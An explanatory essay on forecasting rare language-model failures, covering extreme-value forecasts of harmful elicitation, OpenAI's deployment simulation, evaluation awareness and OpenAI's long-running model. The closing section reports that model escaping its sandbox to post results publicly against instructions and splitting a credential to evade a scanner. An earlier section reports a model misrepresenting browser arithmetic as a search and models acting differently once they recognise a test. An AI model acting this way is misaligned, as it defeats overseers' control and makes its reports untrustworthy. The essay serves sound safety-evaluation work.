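A test with no failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses that information to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal every time in a short test may still have a chance of one in 10,000. They convert each probability *p* to a score,

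ψ = −log(−log *p*),

and look only at the ten highest scores in the test. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory gives a few standard shapes for the top end of a distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, the score of the worst prompt among *n* rises in a straight line with log *n*. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten points and extend it.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log₁₀ *p* by the same proportion, where *p* is the worst prompt's chance of eliciting the behaviour. Suppose that chance is one in 10⁶ for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is 2.67, or about one in 460, for the worst prompt in 10,000, and 1.78, or one in 60, for the worst in 100,000. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 prompts would therefore have reason to worry about a deployment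 with 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on prompts asking Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

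The contrast was larger for forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a probability that no test prompt had exceeded. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while those from the log-normal curve were off by a factor of thousands. This is consistent with Benedict's warning about predicting extreme cases from a curve that fits the middle of the data.

Most of these experiments saved time by measuring the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. A smaller experiment sampled up to 500 whole answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three-quarters of its forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

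The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same source. This was true in the experiments, where a language model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Their deployments were also at most about 1,000 times larger than their tests, whereas a service with 100 million requests a day handles 100,000 times as many prompts in one day as a 1,000-prompt test. They expect the line to extend that far, and it may, but ten points from a test set can't reveal a rare type of prompt that behaves differently from the rest.

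### Forecasts checked after release

Until recently, hardly anyone outside an AI company could compare a model's pre-release evaluation with its behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at OpenAI for several releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. A grading model then checks these answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and the rate it finds is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

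According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The Air Force's test figures for the A-7D were much further off. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

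The preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a naive forecast, which assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation did not beat it overall: it was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is an advantage because safety teams care most about large changes, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much.

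The more relevant comparison for existing practice is with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92 percent of the time, and the challenging prompts 54 percent, barely better than chance. Hard prompts are useful for finding out whether a model can fail, but they seem to be a poor guide to how often it will.

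Williams and colleagues could also separate the causes of error, which the armed services mostly could not. They simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining gap came from the simulation rather than a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, for example from tools that worked differently than in the real service. Without that problem, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

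Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's data. An independent auditor could get a rough forecast without the company's data, at least for ordinary chat.

The same grader labels the forecast and the result, so a failure it can't recognise is missing from both, and the two still agree. The figures exclude business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million requests a day, behaviour just below that threshold would still occur nearly 500 times a day.

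### When the model recognises the test

Real conversations are also less likely than invented ones to be identified by the model as tests. This matters because a model may behave differently when it identifies a test, which makes the evaluation unrepresentative of use. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 percent of the requests it treats as real and never on those it identifies as tests. If it identifies three-quarters of the evaluation prompts as tests, the evaluation will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.25 percent. If it identifies all of them, the evaluation will show a rate of zero, however many prompts there are. Laboratory tests similarly missed the excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesels, whose software detected the test conditions.

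OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. This shows that the problem can grow during training, though one run can't show how common such a rise is.

Williams and colleagues later measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a second copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They also searched the first copy's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming:

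| Measure | Real use | Older kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 5.4% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84 to 76% |

The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three.

The first row shows only that the model can recognise a test when somebody asks. The second copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, distinguishes it from a model's propensity to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and to act on the conclusion. The propensity is what distorts a safety result, but the benchmark leaves it out because methods for measuring it are still at an early stage. Even the ability is hard to measure, because the result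 depends on how the tester words the question and which model produced the transcripts.

Reading a model's reasoning gets closer to measuring the propensity, but the results vary greatly between tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six openly available models, each of which wrote 3,000 answers to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model recognized the test, and most of the remaining signs were weak or ambiguous. At most 0.2 percent of any model's answers mentioned the test explicitly or adapted to it. These models may be less likely than GPT-5.2 to recognize a test, the MASK prompts may look more natural, or the models may recognize the test without writing that down. The last possibility is the most troublesome because a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss it.

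A model can mention a test without behaving differently because of it. To show that the appearance of a test changed its behavior, researchers have to vary how much the same task looks like a test and compare what the model does, much as California's regulators did with the Volkswagen.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI had given some employees access to it under monitoring, and paused access after the behavior appeared.

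In one incident, the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest. It had been told to post results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's rules called for posting them on the public site GitHub. The model was in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. It searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. This happened during an internal evaluation, so a test can expose such behaviour if the model has enough time and a closed environment to break out of.

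In another incident, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces that its program rejoined at runtime, so the scanner never received the whole credential. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI has not published a list of what the earlier evaluations covered. It says only that they missed these behaviours, and that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss what a persistent model does. Task length alone could explain part of this. If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious violation, a ten-step task goes wrong about once in 1,000 tries, while a 5,000-step task goes wrong 39 percent of the time. Evaluations of a persistent model therefore need to sample whole tasks, because 10,000 short prompts would not measure how often long tasks fail. The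 steps are also not independent, since a model that meets an obstacle may keep trying until it gets past it.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session and alert the user. Engineers then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine if it had not timed out. The company restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

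The replay is good evidence about the faults OpenAI already knew of, but much weaker evidence about others. OpenAI did not say how many tasks the model had run before or after the pause, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate for either period.
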